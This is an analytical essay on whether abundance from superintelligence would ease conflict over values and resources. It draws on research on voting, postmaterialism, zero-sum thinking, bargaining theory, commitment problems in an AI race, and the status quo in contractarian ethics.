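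Some people will refuse even an apology. Ramadan Shallah, who led Palestinian Islamic Jihad, told two of the researchers in 2009 that he would never accept the existence of a state of Israel. A mediator could hardly find an apology that would satisfy him, but might still get him to observe a truce if its terms didn't require him to say that the other side had any right to be there.

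## Do people quarrel less over values as they grow richer?

A truce with someone like Shallah would stop the killing without changing what either side believes. Something similar may have happened to whole countries as they became richer, and two centuries of economic growth offer a partial test. World output per person has risen roughly fifteenfold since 1820, according to inflation-adjusted estimates by the economic historians of the Maddison Project, published in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024). That is nearly four doublings, while Drexler's thousandfold growth would take about ten.

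Some conflicts over means have almost disappeared from the richest countries. Crowds in eighteenth-century England and France often rioted over the price of bread, but such riots are now rare there. The link between wealth and conflicts over ends is less clear. The last of Europe's great wars of religion ended in 1648, long before incomes began to rise steadily, so modern growth can't have ended them. In the twentieth century, some of the world's richest states fought two world wars, the second partly over ideologies only a few decades old.

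Civil wars are less common in richer countries, according to earlier research cited in *Party Ideologies and Political Polarization-Driven Conflicts* (2025). The paper also cites a finding that religious discrimination multiplies the odds of conflict by 2.6, so people fight over more than scarce goods.

### Can the rich afford to vote on their values?

Economists call something a luxury good if people devote a larger share of their spending to it as they get richer. In *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025) propose that values work similarly in politics, with richer voters giving their values more weight relative to their material interests. The paper doesn't claim that poor people have weaker values.

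In their model, a voter's utility is

U = [1 − *w*(*y*)] × *M* + *w*(*y*) × *P*

where *y* is the logarithm of income. *M* falls as economic policy moves away from what would suit the voter's wallet, and *P* falls as policy moves away from the voter's values. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with income. Suppose a woman with liberal values would gain 2 points materially from a conservative victory and lose 3 points by her values. When *w* is 0.3, she votes conservative, because 0.7 × 2 is more than 0.3 × 3. If she gets richer and *w* rises to 0.5, she votes liberal, even if she now has more to gain from tax cuts and her material gain has grown to 2.5. If *w* were fixed, every voter would switch to the conservatives above some level of income. In this model, some liberals never do.

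Diminishing marginal utility might explain why *w* rises, but Enke and colleagues point out that it doesn't always raise *w*, because richer voters also have more income to tax. With logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel out, and a 1% tax reduces a millionaire's well-being by as much as a clerk's. If the elasticity of marginal utility is 1.5, as Groom and Maddison estimated for Britain, a thousandfold rise in income shrinks the loss of well-being from that tax to about a thirtieth. So if wants are satisfied quickly, as Drexler would like, people have less reason to fight over taxes, and more of politics is about values.

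To test the idea, Enke and his colleagues asked 1,198 American voters for their opinions on five economic issues, such as health care and the minimum wage, and five social ones, such as abortion and immigration. Each voter then divided 100 points among them according to how much each issue would affect their choice of candidate. Voters with household incomes below $10,000 gave the social issues about 42 points, and those with at least $150,000 gave them about 47.5, or 13% more.

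That is a small change for incomes at least fifteen times apart, which is about how much world incomes have grown since 1820. Even the richest group gave more than half its points to economic issues. The difference between the least and most religious voters was nearly three times as large as the difference between the income groups. If the same trend held for a thousandfold rise in income, the average voter's points for social issues would rise from 45 to about 58. This projection goes too far beyond the data to rely on, but it suggests that wealth alone changes people's priorities slowly.

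The survey also can't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of rank. A woman who earns $150,000 is richer than her great-grandparents were, but also richer than most of her neighbours. If she pays more attention to abortion because she is richer than other people, making everyone richer won't have the same effect.

Income makes more difference to how people vote. In a representative sample of about 4,000 Americans at the 2016 election, Enke and his colleagues found that values divided rich voters more sharply than poor ones. Among the richest third, people with very conservative moral values were 60 percentage points more likely to vote Republican than people with very liberal ones. Among the poorest third, the gap was 46 points. *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Polarization*, an earlier version of the paper, also predicts that the parties will move further apart on social issues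 over time if they follow their supporters. This would probably make politics more bitter, since moral values are uniquely divisive according to *Varieties of Values*, in which Jung and Clifford examined 21 values.

### The trouble with measuring a change of values

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed a broader shift of this kind in 1971. He thought people continue to value most what was scarce when they were young. Europeans who grew up amid post-war prosperity would therefore care less about prices and public order than their parents did, and more about freedom and self-expression. He called these newer priorities "postmaterialist".

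Ronald Inglehart's best-known survey question asks people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. People who choose the first two are classed as materialists, those who choose the last two as postmaterialists, and everyone else as mixed. Younger people in rich countries have tended to give more postmaterialist answers.

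Critics doubted that these answers show lasting values. *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change* is one of the studies that found such answers depend heavily on the current state of the economy. The list includes rising prices but not unemployment, so when inflation falls and jobs become scarce, a worker worried about losing a job may choose free speech and look like a postmaterialist. In *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, Duch and Taylor (1993) found that economic security in youth had no significant effect on people's later answers, and that the young scored higher because they had more education. Duch and Taylor (1994) also found that, among people who grew up after the war, those from richer times and places scored slightly lower, if anything.

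Davis and Davenport (1999), in *Assessing the Validity of the Postmaterialism Index*, raised an even more basic objection, arguing that individual answers looked much like random choices. Four goals make six possible pairs, so random choices would still class a sixth of the population as materialists and a sixth as postmaterialists. Inglehart (1999) replied that Davis and Davenport had made unwarranted assumptions about how people's first and second choices should be related, and that the index predicted people's other views well. He accepted that inflation affects the answers but still thought there was a lasting change between generations.

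The dispute went on for decades, and Abramson's *Critiques and Counter-Critiques of the Postmaterialism Thesis* summarizes 48 critiques and 18 replies. Younger generations in the West seem to have different priorities from their grandparents, but it is much less certain that growing up rich is the cause. If Duch and Taylor are right about education, a country that became rich overnight might keep its old priorities until its schools changed.

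### Richer countries have drifted apart

If growth led everyone towards the same values, it could settle conflicts over values without anyone having to compromise. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this with surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions about values. The spread between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%. Most of the divergence happened in the earlier surveys, and it has slowed since.

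Income per person was the only national characteristic tested that clearly predicted how unusual a country's values were. Income made a difference in Europe, but no noticeable difference in Asia or Africa. Canada and Hong Kong, for example, both had an income of about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both became more tolerant as they grew richer, but the gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30.

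People in Canada and Hong Kong don't have to agree on values, because they live under different laws. Disagreement within a country is harder to avoid, and Jackson and Medvedev found that it rose in some countries and fell in others, with no general trend. People in rich countries such as Sweden and Norway have come to agree more about divorce and abortion, but people in China and Ghana have also come to agree more, on different values. This is mildly encouraging for Nozick's idea of separate communities, but gives little support to the hope that wealth will bring everyone to the same view.

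It is also unclear what causes what. In a study of 49 nations described in *Cultures and Persons*, the political scientist Christian Welzel found that wealth predicted a later rise in values of freedom and self-expression, and that these values predicted a later rise in wealth. He had to estimate many of the early figures by projecting later trends backwards.

### Does growth make people more tolerant?

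People may be able to care more about their values while being kinder to those who don't share them. The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman makes the best-known case that growth makes people more tolerant in *The moral consequences of economic growth* (2005). He compared periods of rising living standards with periods of stagnation in the United States since the Civil War and in other large Western democracies. He concluded that growth usually brings more opportunity, tolerance of diversity, social mobility, fairness and support for democracy.

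Friedman's explanation is that people judge their lives against both their own past and other people's lives. When most people are doing better than they used to, they care less about how they compare with others, so they can accept the progress of immigrants or minorities without feeling threatened. Like the peace Wallich described, this tolerance depends on continued growth. The American Prospect's review of the book emphasizes that stagnation can breed intolerance even in very prosperous countries. In *Economic Growth and Moral Society*, Friedman adds that the gains must be broadly distributed.

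The New Deal is an awkward case for Friedman because it was a generous programme of reform that came out of the Great Depression. He admits that it doesn't fit, according to a blog review, *Moral consequences of economic growth* (2009). The same depression helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany, so hard times evidently don't determine which way a country will turn. An academic review says Friedman defines moral progress so loosely that readers can't tell whether some of his examples count for or against him. He has only a few dozen periods to compare and a lot of discretion in describing each one, so his history makes the idea plausible but doesn't establish it.

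For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents. Younger people were more inclined than older ones to zero-sum thinking, the belief that one person or group usually gains at another's expense. This may be because they grew up when incomes were rising more slowly. The incomes of the poorer half of Americans grew by 12% to 88% per decade before 1970, but since then the change per decade has ranged from a 5% fall to a 14% rise.

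Chinoy and colleagues tested whether young people everywhere are more zero-sum and grow out of it. They used international surveys that ask people to place themselves between two statements, "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". Because countries grew fast at different times, the researchers could compare people of the same age who had grown up under different conditions. Among 91,029 people, those who had seen faster growth in their first twenty years were less zero-sum. In EIG's interview *The Roots of Our Zero-Sum Moment* (2026), co-author Stefanie Stantcheva says that in poorer countries that are now growing quickly, the young are instead less zero-sum than the old.

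This is better evidence for the hopeful view than Friedman's history, but the effect is tiny. Growth of 5% a year makes a country 2.7 times richer in twenty years, yet people who grew up with that much growth scored less than 0.02 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than people who grew up with none. If the same relationship held at any rate of growth, a country that grew a thousand times richer during someone's childhood would see the average answer move from the middle of the scale to about a third of the way along it. Many people would still believe that others get rich at their expense.

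Americans who had risen above their parents' position were also less inclined to zero-sum thinking, while those who had fallen below it were not noticeably more inclined to it. Both findings fit Friedman's view that people compare themselves with their own past, though he might have expected a fall to do more harm.

Wealthy surroundings don't seem to have the same effect as growth. Stantcheva says zero-sum thinking is stronger in New York than in any other state, and stronger among people with doctorates or degrees in law or medicine than among those with less advanced degrees. She isn't sure whether competition for housing and careers makes people think this way or whether people who think this way seek out competition. If competition is the cause, abundance would solve only part of the problem, because people would still compete for positional goods.

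### More moral and less violent

Enke's and Chinoy's findings are easy to reconcile. The questions about zero-sum thinking concern wealth, trade, immigration and the progress of ethnic groups, which are mostly conflicts over means. None is about whether abortion is murder or whether God forbids a town in the valley. People could come to believe that their neighbours' wealth costs them nothing and still want to change how those neighbours live. They might give that wish more attention as they worried less about money.

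Disagreement could therefore become less violent even as more of it concerns morality. This seems to describe the richest democracies, where people on both sides of the abortion debate march, vote and go to court, and very few kill over it. That is a great improvement on the wars of religion, but it does not make everyone better off in their own judgment, since a person who loses a peaceful vote on abortion may consider the result a catastrophe.

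Wealth may not be what keeps rich countries peaceful. They also tend to have more schooling, pensions, honest courts and competent police, so comparing them with poor countries can't show which of these matters most. Some Middle Eastern countries are useful exceptions because oil made them rich quickly, without the institutions that developed alongside wealth in Europe. Jackson and Medvedev note that religion has not declined there as it has in the West, and in some of these countries has grown stronger with wealth. They suggest that religion may need more time to decline, or that wealth and influence allowed these countries to assert an identity distinct from the West. Sudden wealth from superintelligence might resemble oil wealth more than Europe's two centuries of growth.

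### From four doublings to ten

Growth of a few per cent a year is weak evidence about the effects of a thousandfold jump. No society has been so rich that its poorest members had all the material goods they could use, so nobody has observed what people would fight about then. Past growth also came slowly enough for several generations to adjust to it, and it depended on the work of ordinary people, who could strike for a share of the gains. They would lose that leverage if machines did all the work, and Friedman and Stantcheva both think growth has to reach most people before it changes attitudes.

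Abundance could probably ease conflicts over means more than past growth has, if most people shared in it. A family whose income doubles still has bills to worry about, but one whose income rises a thousandfold does not. Abundance may also make conflicts over ends more dangerous than the past suggests. Enke and his colleagues measured only a small shift towards values, but all the voters in their survey still had material interests at stake. Nobody knows how hard people would fight over values if those interests almost vanished.

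Another worry is that wealth may grow faster than attitudes can change. Economic growth in childhood may shape how people see the world, and the politicians and generals who make Drexler's single large decision about the new wealth will have grown up with growth of a few per cent a year at most. Their children may find it much easier to believe that there is enough for everyone, but they will be too young to take part in the decision.

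## Would rivals reach an agreement that benefits them all?

Even leaders who expected abundance and wanted it might not agree on how to achieve it. People often fail to reach deals that they would all prefer, and war is the most destructive example.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100. A would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can then expect 50 from a war and B 30, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that such a division exists whenever war is costly and the two sides agree on the odds. He asked what stops rational leaders from finding it or keeping to it.

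Rivals may fail to reach an agreement because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan was stronger than many Russians believed. Japan couldn't convince Russia by announcing this, because Russia would have assumed it was bluffing, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. AI could make this problem worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that satellites can show a rival's data centres but not which algorithms run inside them.

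Better information isn't always enough, though. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understand each other's strength quite well. Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming surer of what Hitler wanted.

### A promise that A can't make

The other obstacle is that one side may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war today, and war would destroy 20% of all future wealth. A expects to have superintelligence next year, which would raise its chance of winning to 90%.

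If B fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 80%, or 40% of the total. If B waits, A can expect 72% from a war and will never accept less, so B will get at most 28%. A would gladly promise B half, because a war today would leave A with only 40% on average too. But nothing would force A to keep that promise next year. So B attacks, although both would have done better with an equal split. A could offer B this year's entire income, but that makes little difference when many years follow.

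Powell derives a general condition for this. If the parties care enough about the future, war breaks out when the shift in power is worth more than peace would save. In the example, what A can expect to get from fighting rises by 32% of the total, and peace saves only 20%. The same condition covers surprise attacks, because a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first. If war destroys 20% of the total, no agreement is stable once attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

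Fearon stresses that a declining state like B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily because it fears an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but everyone knew it would have little reason to keep its word. Fearon doesn't think this caused the First World War by itself, but it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

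The LessWrong essay applies this reasoning to a race between states. It estimates more than a 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage, one that nobody else could check, if it alone developed superintelligence. If that country could guarantee that it would share the resulting wealth, its rivals would much prefer a share to risking a nuclear war. Without a guarantee, they have a reason to attack before it develops superintelligence.

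A company is in a slightly better position, because courts can enforce its contracts. It could sign away most of its future profits today, and the promise would be binding as long as the state remained stronger than the company. If superintelligence let the company ignore the courts, its promise would be no more credible than A's, and a government that expected this might seize the company first.

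Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains for this reason. Suppose A gave B enough chips and access to its models that A's chance of winning rose only to 70%. B could then get up to 44% by waiting, which may be more than the 40% it expects from war, and A would keep at least 56%. The right amount to give would be hard to judge, because the models might help B overtake A.

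### When the first share decides the rest

Drexler's two parties divide the new wealth once, and their shares don't affect who is stronger afterwards. But a party can invest its wealth to gain more or use it to buy weapons. Once machines do all the work, nobody can catch up by working hard, so if everyone reinvested at the same rate, the initial shares would last indefinitely. If A's capital grew by 30% a year and B's by 25%, A's share of their combined capital would rise from half to 88% in fifty years. An early lead in space could also last if whoever reached a star first could hold it.

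Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI writes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration might take a country that now has 15% to 95%. He adds that wealth and power don't always go together. North Korea's economy is a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and its artillery near Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

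When shares bring power, rivals may fear making even small concessions. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. The two countries went to war. But in later work that Powell discusses, Fearon proved that a state can keep making concessions without a war if each one changes the odds of winning only slightly. War becomes a danger when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. Rivals could probably adjust their shares of ordinary factories bit by bit, but control of the first working superintelligence, like control of the pass, may change the odds abruptly.

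Large and rapid shifts in economic power have been "exceedingly rare", according to Monteiro and Debs (2018) in *An Economic Theory of War*. This is a good reason to doubt that growth explains many earlier wars. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because thousandfold growth within a few decades would be such a shift unless everyone grew at the same time.

### Does a bigger prize make war more likely?

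Whether abundance would prevent a war depends on what the war would destroy. Powell's condition compares the shift in power with the share of wealth a war would destroy, so if a war always destroyed 20% of future wealth, thousandfold growth would make no difference. If a war destroyed 20% of today's wealth and the winner still enjoyed the growth, the loss would be only 0.02% of the new total, and a tiny shift in power would be enough to start a war. If a war ended all hope of growth, hardly any shift would be large enough to start one. Drexler's arithmetic of greed and risk assumes this last case.

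These figures treat every unit of wealth as equally valuable. Diminishing marginal utility makes A less greedy, but it also affects how willing B is to trust A. Suppose B can either wait or strike now, which would leave both sides as they are today. If B waits and A keeps its word, they divide the new total equally. If A breaks its word, B ends up with a tenth of what it has today. The table shows how confident B must be that A will keep its word for waiting to be the better choice.

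| B's utility | 50% growth | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| ln *c* | 85% | 25% |
| −1/*c* | 96% | 90% |

With logarithmic utility, abundance helps a lot, because B has so much to gain that it should accept even a poor chance of getting it. With −1/*c*, abundance barely helps, because a modest gain nearly satisfies B's wants. A fortune would add little beyond that, while poverty would be terrible. Quickly satisfied wants therefore both help and hurt Drexler's argument, since they make a strong party less likely to grab and a frightened one more likely to strike first.

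### Coffee and oil

Civil wars provide some evidence about how new wealth affects violence. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) studied Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government had been fighting for decades. World prices for coffee and oil changed sharply for reasons that had little to do with the war, so for each commodity, Dube and Vargas could compare districts that produced a lot of it with districts that didn't.

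Coffee and oil prices had opposite effects on violence. When coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, violence rose more in coffee-growing districts than elsewhere. In a 2008 draft, Dube and Vargas estimated the increase at 4% for guerrilla attacks and 7% for paramilitary attacks. Both estimates were more than four times as high in a later version. When oil prices rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 13% in the average oil-producing district.

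Dube and Vargas attribute the difference to who earns the money. Growing coffee takes a lot of labour, so a higher price raises rural wages and gives young men less reason to join armed groups. Oil production relies on machinery and few workers, so a higher price does little for wages but gives armed groups more to steal. These groups drilled so many holes in Colombia's main pipeline that people called it "the flute", and the mayors of six oil towns let one paramilitary group control more than half of their budgets.

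The pattern seems to hold beyond Colombia. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) combined 46 natural experiments and found that commodity prices had no effect on conflict on average. Higher farm prices tended to reduce conflict, while higher oil prices increased it. Higher prices for minerals dug by hand, such as some gold and diamonds, also increased conflict. These minerals employ many workers but are easy to loot. The farming result is less certain than the oil result because it varies more between studies.

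Wealth from AI would probably resemble oil wealth. Data centres and robot factories could produce enormous incomes with almost no workers, and whoever controlled the government could tax or seize them. A generous basic income might discourage people from fighting, as coffee wages did, provided that they lost it if they took up arms. But machines might also replace the recruits, in which case the basic income would do little to prevent fighting.

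The size of the boom may also matter less than how much it raises wages relative to the wealth available to steal. In the model that Dube and Vargas use, the number of fighters depends on this ratio, so if both rose a thousandfold, just as many people would fight. But the model doesn't account for people valuing extra money less as they get richer. Ben Garfinkel, whom Assadi quotes, argues that prosperity makes robbing a neighbour more profitable but also makes people more satisfied with what they have, and that the second effect is stronger. The evidence from Colombia can't settle this, because even a good coffee harvest left farmers there far from satisfied.

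### Drexler's reply

Drexler agrees that abundance doesn't make rivals safe from each other. In AI Prospects, he argues that uncertainty about who would win, limited transparency and strong defences could help.

He thinks no state can be confident of winning a race to superintelligence. Nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve, what rivals have built in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would end, and he expects this uncertainty to last until it is too late to change course. The example with A and B supports him. Suppose either side might pull ahead, and B would get at most 28% if A pulled ahead and at least 72% if B did. If the chances were equal, B could expect about 50% from waiting, compared with 40% from war. B should attack only if it thinks A's chance of pulling ahead is above 73%.

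This could change quickly if one side learned that it was losing. The LessWrong essay recommends more openness about AI capabilities because it makes bluffing harder, but warns that a country may become more willing to fight if it discovers how far ahead its rival is. Drexler proposes negotiated arrangements that would show whether a rival was preparing to attack without exposing its other secrets. Software could black out sensitive details, limit how many questions inspectors ask and when, and require several parties to approve each request.

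He relies most on the argument that AI-run industry could build defensive systems so fast and on such a scale that attacking would be pointless, and a neighbour's wealth would then be no threat. If A couldn't win a war however large its lead, B could safely wait. Cheap defence would also remove another motive for war that Powell describes, which is that one war can cost less than arming against the same enemy forever.

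The danger would come while rivals were building their defences. Assadi points out that if one nuclear power learned to block missiles before the others did, it might be able to conquer the world. Missile defences would then be as alarming as weapons. That is why Drexler wants rivals to build them together and check each other's work, though they would have to trust each other enough to start.

A rival's wealth can also be a threat even if the rival never attacks. In Fearon's view, the United States fought Iraq in 1991 to prevent it from dominating the oil supply, not because it feared an Iraqi invasion of America. A superintelligent economy that controlled everyone's medicines or computer chips would have similar power over its customers. B would be safe from this only if it could make these goods itself, which abundance might allow.

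### Contracts that enforce themselves

A and B would have no problem if A could bind its future self. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make contracts unbreakable, and they also imagine huge numbers of AI delegates searching for deals that benefit both sides. Assadi agrees that AI advisers could help leaders foresee the results of their choices. He suggests that Europe's leaders might have held back in 1914 if they had expected a total war instead of a limited one.

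He also discusses several ways to make promises binding, such as having each state put a large deposit in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the agreement. In the example, A could demand up to 92% of the total next year, because B could expect only 8% from a war by then. To guarantee an equal split, A would have to deposit more than 42% of all future wealth with a party it couldn't overpower, and there may be no such party.

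Rivals might instead build robots together to enforce their treaty, but each would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with them. Assadi gives an example from a 2015 programming contest, where entrants hid flaws in innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The winning program could be tricked into accepting an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a state could have got credit for scrapping fakes.

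Some writers expect AI systems to prove their good faith by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this would work, because the code of a neural network may be no easier to read than a brain. The LessWrong essay suggests building a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country subjugate others. This would reassure rivals only if they could confirm that nobody would retrain it.

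All these methods have a timing problem, because B needs a guarantee before A has superintelligence, but the best tools for providing one may not exist until then. Weaker AI might be good enough to supply those tools sooner, but governments would have to start using that AI while they still had roughly equal power.

Better bargaining could also make it easier to use threats against people with different values. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that even a few threats carried out could cancel the gains from trade, because on many moral views bad things matter more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce. If a harm counted fifty times as much as a benefit of the same size, spending 1% of resources on harm would wipe out the good that another 50% could do. Even threats that nobody carries out could transfer resources to less scrupulous people.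 MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that every group would accept a legal system that prevented this. They call the public literature on threats very limited, since learning about the subject can make threats more likely and researchers are reluctant to publish. They also say they haven't studied it much themselves, despite its importance.

### An outcome that nobody chose

If rivals can't reach an agreement, competition may lead to an outcome none of them wanted. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future" and compares it to the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Most people probably wouldn't have chosen this change, but nobody could stop it.

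He thinks a world government, strong cooperation between states or a lasting advantage for defence could each prevent an evolutionary future, and that it is hard to see what else would. Someone who gives each of these a 50% chance of failing, even if the others have failed, should put the risk of such a future at one in eight or higher. Cooperation doesn't always require a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing by drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along one spot each day, and they enforced the rule themselves. But they could see each other's boats, and none of them was about to become strong enough to take over the whole fishery.

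Competition could also use up the abundance. Economic growth may eventually reach a physical limit while populations keep rising, until each person or digital mind has barely enough to survive. A society that spent its wealth on art, worship or family life could lose ground to one that spent everything on copying itself and claiming more space. The first society could ignore such a rival only if it had very strong defences or was too far away to reach. The people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could get there.

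## Which of the many possible improvements should be chosen?

Suppose the rivals avoid a war, find a way to commit to a deal, and start dividing the new wealth. Each will insist on a Pareto improvement, but that requirement hardly narrows the choice, and it narrows it less as the world becomes richer. If A and B start with half a unit each and the total grows to 1.5, a deal must give A between a third and two thirds of the total. If the total grows to 1,000, A's share can be anything from 0.05% to 99.95%.

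### Five ways to divide 1,000 units

Now suppose A has logarithmic utility and B has linear utility. The obvious division is 500 units each. If A then gave B half of her share, she would lose only a tenth of the utility she had gained from growth, while B's gain would rise by half. Perhaps a good rule should take account of that.

One that does is Nash bargaining, which picks the deal with the largest product of gains, as it did for Dora and Emil. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the example of Bill and Jack, who have no money and swap belongings. The rule picks the swap that gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. By their own scores Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60, and no other swap has a larger product. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It never picks a deal when another would make both people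 better off, it treats them alike when their positions are alike, it doesn't depend on the scale of either person's scores, and its choice stays the same when options it didn't pick are removed.

Because of the last condition, Nash's rule can leave someone worse off when more becomes possible, as *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) explains. This is awkward in a rule for sharing out abundance. Suppose the best deal open to two people gives each of them 75% of the most they could hope for. An invention then adds an option that gives one of them 100% and the other 70%. The new option has the higher product (0.70 instead of about 0.56), so Nash's rule picks it, and the second person drops from 75% to 70%.

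Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced that condition and got a different rule, which gives both people the same fraction of the most each could gain without making the other worse off than now. After the invention, the rule would give each of them 77% of that maximum gain, by drawing lots between options if necessary.

A could gain at most 7.60, and B at most 999. The percentages show the share of their maximum that each person gets under each rule.

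| | A receives | A's gain | B receives | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 500 | 6.91 (91%) | 500 | 499.5 (50%) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 207 | 6.03 (79%) | 793 | 792 (79%) |
| Nash | 149 | 5.70 (75%) | 851 | 850 (85%) |

All three rules make both people hundreds of times richer. A's gain is about a fifth larger under the best rule for him than under the worst, while B's is 70% larger. A would accept up to a 17.5% chance of losing the whole deal to get an equal split instead of Nash's division, and B would accept up to a 41% chance to get Nash's division instead of an equal split. B therefore has more at stake in the choice of rule, because he always wants more.

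Other rules give more extreme answers, though all the divisions below are Pareto improvements. An AI that maximized the sum of the two raw gains would give A one unit and B 999. Counting each of A's points as 100 would give her 100 units, and counting each as 500 would give her 500, so choosing the exchange rate between the two scales amounts to choosing the division. Rescaling both so that the most each person could gain counts as 1 looks neutral, and gives A 131 units. The egalitarian rule, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) defines as maximizing the smallest gain, gives A 992 units and B 8 when applied to the raw scores.

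Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's need no exchange rate, which is an advantage when people can't agree on one. The two also tend to give similar results. In *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, Steinerberger (2026) put each person's gains on a scale from 0 to 1 and worked out how far apart the rules could be. In the most extreme case, Nash's rule gives one person 0.5 and the other 1, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives both two thirds. This is mildly reassuring, though getting half of what you could hope for instead of two thirds is not a trivial loss. Adding up gains can differ much more from either rule, because it can give everything to a person with a very slight advantage when the other two would treat both people almost equally.

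A can also object that both rules give her less because she is easily satisfied. If she could convince everyone that her utility was linear too, both would give her 500 units. Nash assumed that each side fully knows the other's tastes, so nobody could gain by pretending. A superintelligence might detect the pretence, but it would have more trouble if A actually made her utility linear before the talks began.

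### Starting from stolen goods

So far A and B have started with equal holdings. Suppose they were equal last year, but B has since taken 0.4 units from A, leaving her with 0.1 and him with 0.9. If nobody bargains and everyone's holdings grow a thousandfold, A ends up with 100 units instead of the 500 she would have had without the theft. Under Nash's rule, measured from today's holdings, she gets 123 instead of 149, a loss 65 times as large as what B took. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, she gets 184 instead of 207. Only the equal split undoes the theft, because it doesn't depend on what anyone had before.

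A would still be more than 1,200 times richer under Nash's rule than she is today. But she may refuse to sign, because the deal treats what B stole as his property and gives her claim to it no weight. Someone whose family lost its land, or whose country lost its independence, could have the same objection to an offer that looked generous by any ordinary measure.

The economist James Buchanan was the best-known defender of starting from the present anyway. "We start from here," he wrote in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*. He denied that this was praise for existing arrangements, and said almost everybody would privately prefer different ones. But he asked who would impose a better distribution without general consent, and what would give them the right. Past wrongs, however many, don't answer that question. He therefore wanted changes to a society's basic rules to require unanimous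 agreement, with real payments to people who would otherwise lose. With Gordon Tullock, he argued in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always want unanimity if decisions took almost no time, effort or money to reach. AI negotiators might bring that closer, although a person who holds out for a larger payment can make agreement expensive however fast the talks go.

Buchanan also thought that the people who benefit most from the existing order might agree to give something up. Suppose two men would end up with 10 units and 2 if they kept fighting. They agree to disarm, which saves each of them 5, so they have 15 and 7. Years later the weaker man has grown stronger, and a fight would now leave them with 6 each. The richer man can see that 15 and 7 won't last, so he may accept 13 and 9 to keep the peace. This prediction depends on his fear of a fight. Buchanan admitted that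 a government determined enough to enforce the existing order could maintain "almost any set of rights". If loyal machines did the enforcing, the richer man would have much less to fear.

Slavery is the hardest test of this view. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, argues that Buchanan's principles logically give slaveowners a veto over abolition, because abolition would take away rights they already hold. Buchanan called slavery obviously unfair and never discussed what his theory implied for abolition, but he did describe slavery as something like a contract, in which the weaker person submits to avoid a worse fate. The philosopher David Gauthier objected that slaves would walk away if someone removed their chains and dismissed the guards. Buchanan replied that if the master would only recapture the slave, the slave has no independent life to compare his position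 with, so there is no benchmark for calling him coerced. This argument seems to me to fail because it lets the master's threat define what the slave could have had.

Britain bought out its slaveowners after passing its abolition law in 1833, and Meadowcroft reports the view that this avoided something like the American Civil War. A world a thousand times richer could afford many such bargains. They would free people sooner than a long war might, but would also reward whoever had made himself the biggest obstacle.

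Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, take the critics seriously but reasonably reply that anyone who rejects the present as a starting point needs some other measure of whether a change is legitimate, and people disagree about that too. Gauthier proposed one such measure, which excludes from the bargaining any gains a person made by leaving someone else worse off than if the two had never met. B would have to return the 0.4 units before the bargaining started, and a master could claim nothing for his slaves.

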